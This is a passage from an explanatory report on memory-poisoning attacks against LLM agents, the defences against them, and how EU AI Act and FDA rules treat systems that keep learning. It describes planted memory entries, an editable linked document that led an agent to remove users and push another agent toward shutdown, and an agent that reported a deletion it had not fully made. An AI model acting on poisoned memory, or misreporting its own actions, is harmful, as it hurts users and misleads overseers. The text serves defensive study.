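| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% |

Most of the difference arose when the models selected what to save. All except Llama saved less often from documents with pushy wording. They saved something from only 12% of these, compared with 53% of the plainly worded ones. Five of the six models were most vulnerable when the false value filled in a missing detail, because the memory held nothing to contradict it.

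The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defences, so Motwani treats the rates as a lower bound. Other studies may overstate the danger. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the success rates reported for one well-known attack were above 70% on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial in which twenty AI researchers were invited to try to break six agents over two weeks. Each agent had its own email account, chat access and files. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents kept long-term notes and daily logs, and could edit their memory and their own operating instructions.

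One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. A check of that entry would have found only a harmless link, but the researcher could still edit the document. When the researcher later added harmful rules, Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get another agent to shut down. It also shared the link with a third agent without being asked.

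In another case, Ash noticed that someone had taken its owner's display name, and it refused to cooperate. The same person then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't access its earlier suspicions, and got Ash to wipe its memory files. An agent can therefore also be at risk when a useful warning doesn't carry over to a new channel.

Many attacks failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake system commands. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which agent failures were possible, so the trial doesn't show how common those failures are.

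### Checking before writing

One defence is to screen entries before the agent stores them. In Motwani's test, a keyword filter made no difference for any model, because a false bank account number contains no suspicious words. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise found that existing checks at this stage perform much worse against attacks that go beyond directly planting a false entry. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested the two defences that Aegis, an open-source memory program, turns on by default, and found that one had not worked as shipped.

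Checking records before an agent's software turns them into skills can catch attacks that a check of the finished skills would miss. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted harmful records that an agent's software turned into skills. A language model flagged 98.5% of the original records as malicious but only 11.4% of the skills made from them, because the rewriting had removed most of the warning signs.

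A cautious agent also rejects useful information. In Motwani's test, GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine bank accounts that arrived in outside documents. Even without any defence, it lacked a necessary detail for 5% of requests.

### Recording where an entry came from

The software can record each entry's source, or provenance, instead of judging whether the entry is true. It can then give more weight to a bank account number the user typed in than to one from an email.

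The October 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, by Chen, Feng and colleagues, cites a 2026 study, *When Memory Becomes Authority*, that compares pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same fact and lead to the same task, but only one includes the user's permission to act on the fact. Agents often lose this difference when they summarise. According to the survey, labels that record the permission cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%.

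Source labels fail if they don't stay with the information as it passes through other tools. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), ranking entries by source stopped a false claim from the web. When the same claim passed through a trusted tool first, it received the tool's higher rank, and the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed again once the software traced the claim back to the web. The drawback was that the agent also ignored a true correction from a low-ranked source.

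### Limits on what a memory may trigger

A label may not stop the model from acting on an untrusted memory, but the software around the model can block such an action until the user confirms it. Motwani compared the two approaches. The last three columns come from runs without an attacker and show the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Attacks that worked, labels only | Attacks that worked, limits enforced | Completed alone, no defence | Completed alone, labels only | Completed alone, limits enforced |
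|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough to protect four models, but Llama acted on untrusted memories almost every time it had nothing better to use. Enforcing the limits stopped every attack except those the simulated user approved by mistake.

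Most models needed more exchanges with the user under labels alone than under enforced limits. With labels alone, the software could merge a user's answer with an older, untrusted entry on the same subject. The merged entry counted as untrusted, so the agent asked the user again. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted entries, and each genuine outside fact required one exchange with the user.

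Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. The 5% figure for Llama is based on a user who approves one bad request in ten, and it rises to 15% if the user approves half of them. The software also stores an approved value as the user's own statement, so one careless click can turn a planted entry into a trusted one.

### Expiry

Old entries can also expire. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule in which an entry's weight falls with the time t since the agent last successfully retrieved it. In its standard form, the rule is

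weight = e^(−(t/η)^κ)

where η sets how long memories last and κ the shape of the decline. With η = 20 sessions, κ = 1 and a cut-off of 0.3, an unused entry disappears after about 24 sessions. But an entry that the agent retrieves every ten sessions never falls below 0.61. The shoe shop's refund entries would survive for this reason, since the agent keeps using them.

Deleting the least useful entries can also leave planted instructions in memory. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested this rule with small models that run on local devices. Planted instructions still worked about 80% of the time because they scored as highly useful. None worked when the score also considered an entry's source, but some worked again when the attacker could forge that source.

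Motwani's software avoided the problem by deleting every untrusted entry after 20 sessions, whether or not the agent had used it. This also removed genuine facts. With limits enforced, between 1% and 7% of requests needed a detail that had expired or that the agent had never saved.

### Rollback

Suppose the shoe shop's owner discovers the first bad refund and deletes the entry about the boots. The entry about the sandals and the rule that refunds make customers happy both remain. Neither mentions the boots, so a search for the original mistake won't find either. The agent then refunds the next customer anyway and stores the refund as another success.

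Ying and colleagues tested this with their planted skills. After they deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that had worked through skills still worked. They used one model and counted an attack as successful if the software selected a harmful skill for a task, without running it. *SkillPoison* (2026) reports that the method produced a complete harmful skill in only three of nine attempts on one other system and in none of nine on another.

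Sometimes even the original entry survives deletion. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely available open-source memory program, keeps a second, unencrypted database of messages and past versions of each memory. When a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into that database. The researchers' fix is an add-on that keeps this history only in temporary memory. In the live trial, Ash similarly deleted a researcher's name from its files and said the record was gone, but the name was still in its current conversation.

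A full rollback has to find everything that came from the bad entry. The add-on for mem0 therefore records which memories and messages were in the model's context each time it wrote a new memory. Deleting every memory written with the bad entry in context is thorough, but it also removes good memories that didn't use it. The software can then write new summaries from what remains.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a method that first withdraws every derived entry, then rebuilds those that still have valid support. In their tests, systems that didn't trace derived entries left 70% to 94% of the invalid memories in use, while this method left none. It restored over 91% of the entries that a full rebuild would have restored, using 57% to 76% of the resources. But the result assumes a complete record of where each entry came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out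 that many systems have lost that record by the time anyone needs it, because their summaries don't keep track of their sources.

Repairing a memory without a good record can do a lot of damage. In *MemSecBench* (2026), which tested 24 combinations of models and memory software, agents removed the planted entry in 86.3% of cases but kept their harmless memories intact in only 62.5%. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 planted entries. It scored each method from 0 to 1, counting both the bad entries removed and the good ones kept. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Scanning for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing.

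Rollback also can't undo everything the agent has done. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that withdraws a false belief about who qualifies for a refund, sets aside the customer profile based on it, and reverses any actions it can. If the agent has already paid the refund, the system can only record the loss.

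## Legal rules for systems that keep learning after release

Regulators usually check a risky product before it goes on sale. This works less well for an AI system that keeps learning, because the version in use next year may differ from the one that passed the check. The EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both let a developer describe future changes in advance and then make them without a new check each time.

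### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules are for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Others qualify because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

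Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such loops. For example, crime forecasts can shape the patrol records that a forecasting system later learns from. The article doesn't prescribe a method or specify how much bias may remain.

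The fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to evasion, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. An intruder who tampers with a training set is clearly "unauthorised", but someone who casts false votes from an ordinary account may not be. However, the list of measures includes data poisoning without restricting who does it.

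In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify several legal shortcomings in these rules and conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. This overlap is useful because a developer who finds a batch of wrong labels often can't tell whether they came from mistakes or an attack.

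In 2026 the EU added a rule that lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, even if the systems aren't high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". For example, a bank could use such data to check whether its fraud model wrongly blocks one ethnic group more than another. The rule requires strict safeguards and doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

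### When a change needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

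CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series whose supporters include Apple and Microsoft, points out that developers can choose how many future changes to cover in the first assessment. The more they cover, the fewer new assessments they will need, but the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The paper's examples show how hard it can be to classify a change. In one, a retailer retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the tool's accuracy for different demographic groups. In another, the retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the tool's settings, which changes the risk without changing any code. CERRE also lists replacing a guardrail among the changes that can alter a system's risks, so updating a high-risk system's guardrail the same day an attack appears could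 raise the same question.

Another example is a hospital that uses several AI systems in sequence. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The developer of A retrains it on data from newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But C was tested with A's old estimates. If the new estimates are lower for some patients, C will wait longer before raising an alarm for them, even though nobody has changed C and the change to A was not substantial.

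Monitoring after sale may catch such problems. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, developers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The duty excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement agencies, so the developer of a police system may never see the records that would reveal a feedback loop.

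### Dates and standards

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start.

| Duty | Systems high-risk by purpose | Products such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against feedback loops and poisoning (Article 15) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
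| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | 2 August 2026, but see below | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | 2 August 2026, but see below | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, so they seem to have kept the general date. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define these systems are postponed, so in practice all three duties will probably start together.

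Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a manufacturer has sold one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model. This discourages manufacturers from making major changes to old models, even to resist a new attack, because all the high-risk rules would then apply at once. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

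Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* explains that the cybersecurity standard covers data poisoning. That standard is still a draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start.

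### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs the FDA's permission again before changing the device significantly. A predetermined change control plan lets it get that permission in advance. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan:

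1. the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. how it will develop, test and introduce them
3. an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Some other changes still need an application, and the usual labelling and quality control duties still apply. Plans are available for high-risk devices that need full approval, devices similar to ones already on sale (the "510(k)" route), and new kinds of lower-risk device. It is unclear how many devices have a plan.

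### One diagnostic model under both sets of rules

Suppose a model alerts doctors to patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs, and its manufacturer retrains it each quarter on hospital records. Each quarter, 200 of 10,000 patients have a clot, 150 with typical symptoms and 50 with unusual ones. Doctors scan everyone the model flags, but only a fifth of the clot patients it misses. The hospital lists the other missed patients as having no clot.

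The first version catches 90% of the typical cases and 50% of the unusual ones. Later versions train on records that wrongly list many patients with unusual symptoms as healthy. Suppose the second version therefore catches only 40% of the unusual cases, and the third only 30%.

| Version | Clots caught | Clots in the records | Share caught, according to the records | True share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
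| First | 160 | 168 | 95.2% | 80.0% |
| Second | 155 | 164 | 94.5% | 77.5% |
| Third | 150 | 160 | 93.8% | 75.0% |

The true share falls by 5 percentage points, but the records show a fall of only about 1.5 points because most of the clots the model misses are never recorded.

In its FDA application, the manufacturer could list quarterly retraining as a planned change and promise to release a new version only if it catches at least 90% of recorded clots. All three versions would pass, and the second and third would need no new application. A better plan would test each version on a separate group of patients who had all been scanned, whatever the model predicted. On a group with the same mix of symptoms, even the first version would fail. The impact assessment is a natural place to discuss this problem. The FDA's reviewers could insist on the better test, but they need to notice the problem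 at the start because they won't review each new version.

Collecting such a group is expensive. If the model flags 500 patients a quarter and 40 of the other 9,500 have clots, scanning 500 of them at random would find only about two of the 40. A manufacturer would probably have to pool scans from many hospitals, and would expose many healthy people to radiation.

In the EU, the model would count as high-risk from August 2028 if medical device law requires an outside check. Article 15 would then require the manufacturer to address the loop. But the European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so a manufacturer whose engineers start each retraining by hand could argue that the rule on feedback loops doesn't apply, even though the loop is the same. The manufacturer would still have to meet the article's general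 requirement that a system perform consistently throughout its life.

Quarterly retraining would not require a new assessment if the manufacturer had included it in the first one and the results stayed within the stated limits. But limits or monitoring based on hospital records would be as weak as the first FDA plan. The AI Act has the advantage of explicitly covering feedback loops, while the FDA's plans commit the manufacturer to a test that a regulator has read. The European rules for medical devices may change before 2028, because the Commission can limit parts of Article 15 where device law already gives equal protection.

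### Fast fixes or careful review

The best argument for fast updates is that a slow review leaves users exposed to a weakness the developer already knows how to fix. Attackers can study a released model for as long as it stays the same, and once one of them publishes a successful attack, others can copy it. If every fix requires months of paperwork, developers may also make fewer fixes.

The best argument for review is that an update reaches every user at once and can do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users had passed OpenAI's own tests. Attackers can also exploit fast retraining by staging a fake attack so that the developer trains on their data. An outside reviewer may notice harms that the developer doesn't measure, such as the missed clots.

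Whether to review a fix before releasing it depends on whether review would prevent more harm than the delay allows. Suppose an attack causes two wrong diagnoses a day and review takes 60 days, so waiting allows 120 wrong diagnoses. Suppose also that review lowers the chance of releasing a faulty update from 5% to 1%. If a faulty update would cause 1,000 wrong diagnoses before anyone noticed, review prevents 40 on average, so releasing the fix at once is better. If it would cause 10,000, review prevents 400, so waiting is better. Long label delays strengthen the case for review because faults go unnoticed for longer.

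Approving changes in advance avoids much of this conflict when the developer can predict the changes. It helps less against adaptive attackers, who look for something the developer didn't predict. A plan could instead describe how the developer will respond to any new attack. For instance, the developer could add examples of the attack to the training data and release the new version only if accuracy on a fixed set of patients doesn't fall. Regulators would have to decide how general such a plan may be, since their approval means little if the plan allows almost any retraining.

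The AI Act has no special route for urgent security fixes. Article 20 requires a developer that finds its system no longer complies to correct, disable or withdraw it immediately, but doesn't exempt the correction from a new assessment. Article 46 lets national authorities allow a system to be used before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life, but medical devices follow the exceptions in their own law. Many ordinary patches may need no exception, because, as CERRE notes, EU product guidance treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, applies a similar test, based on whether an update brings new or greater risks.

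US law is more explicit about security. Manufacturers of internet-connected medical devices must patch critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible, outside their regular update cycle if necessary. The FDA generally doesn't require a new 510(k) application for a change whose only effect is to strengthen the device's security.

Retraining a diagnostic model against a new attack rarely fits that description. A normal patch fixes a software vulnerability without changing diagnoses, whereas new weights can change the diagnosis of a patient unconnected to the attack. Unless a plan already covers the retraining, the manufacturer may need a new review in either system. In the meantime, it can turn the model off or return to an earlier approved version, but that version may have the same weakness.
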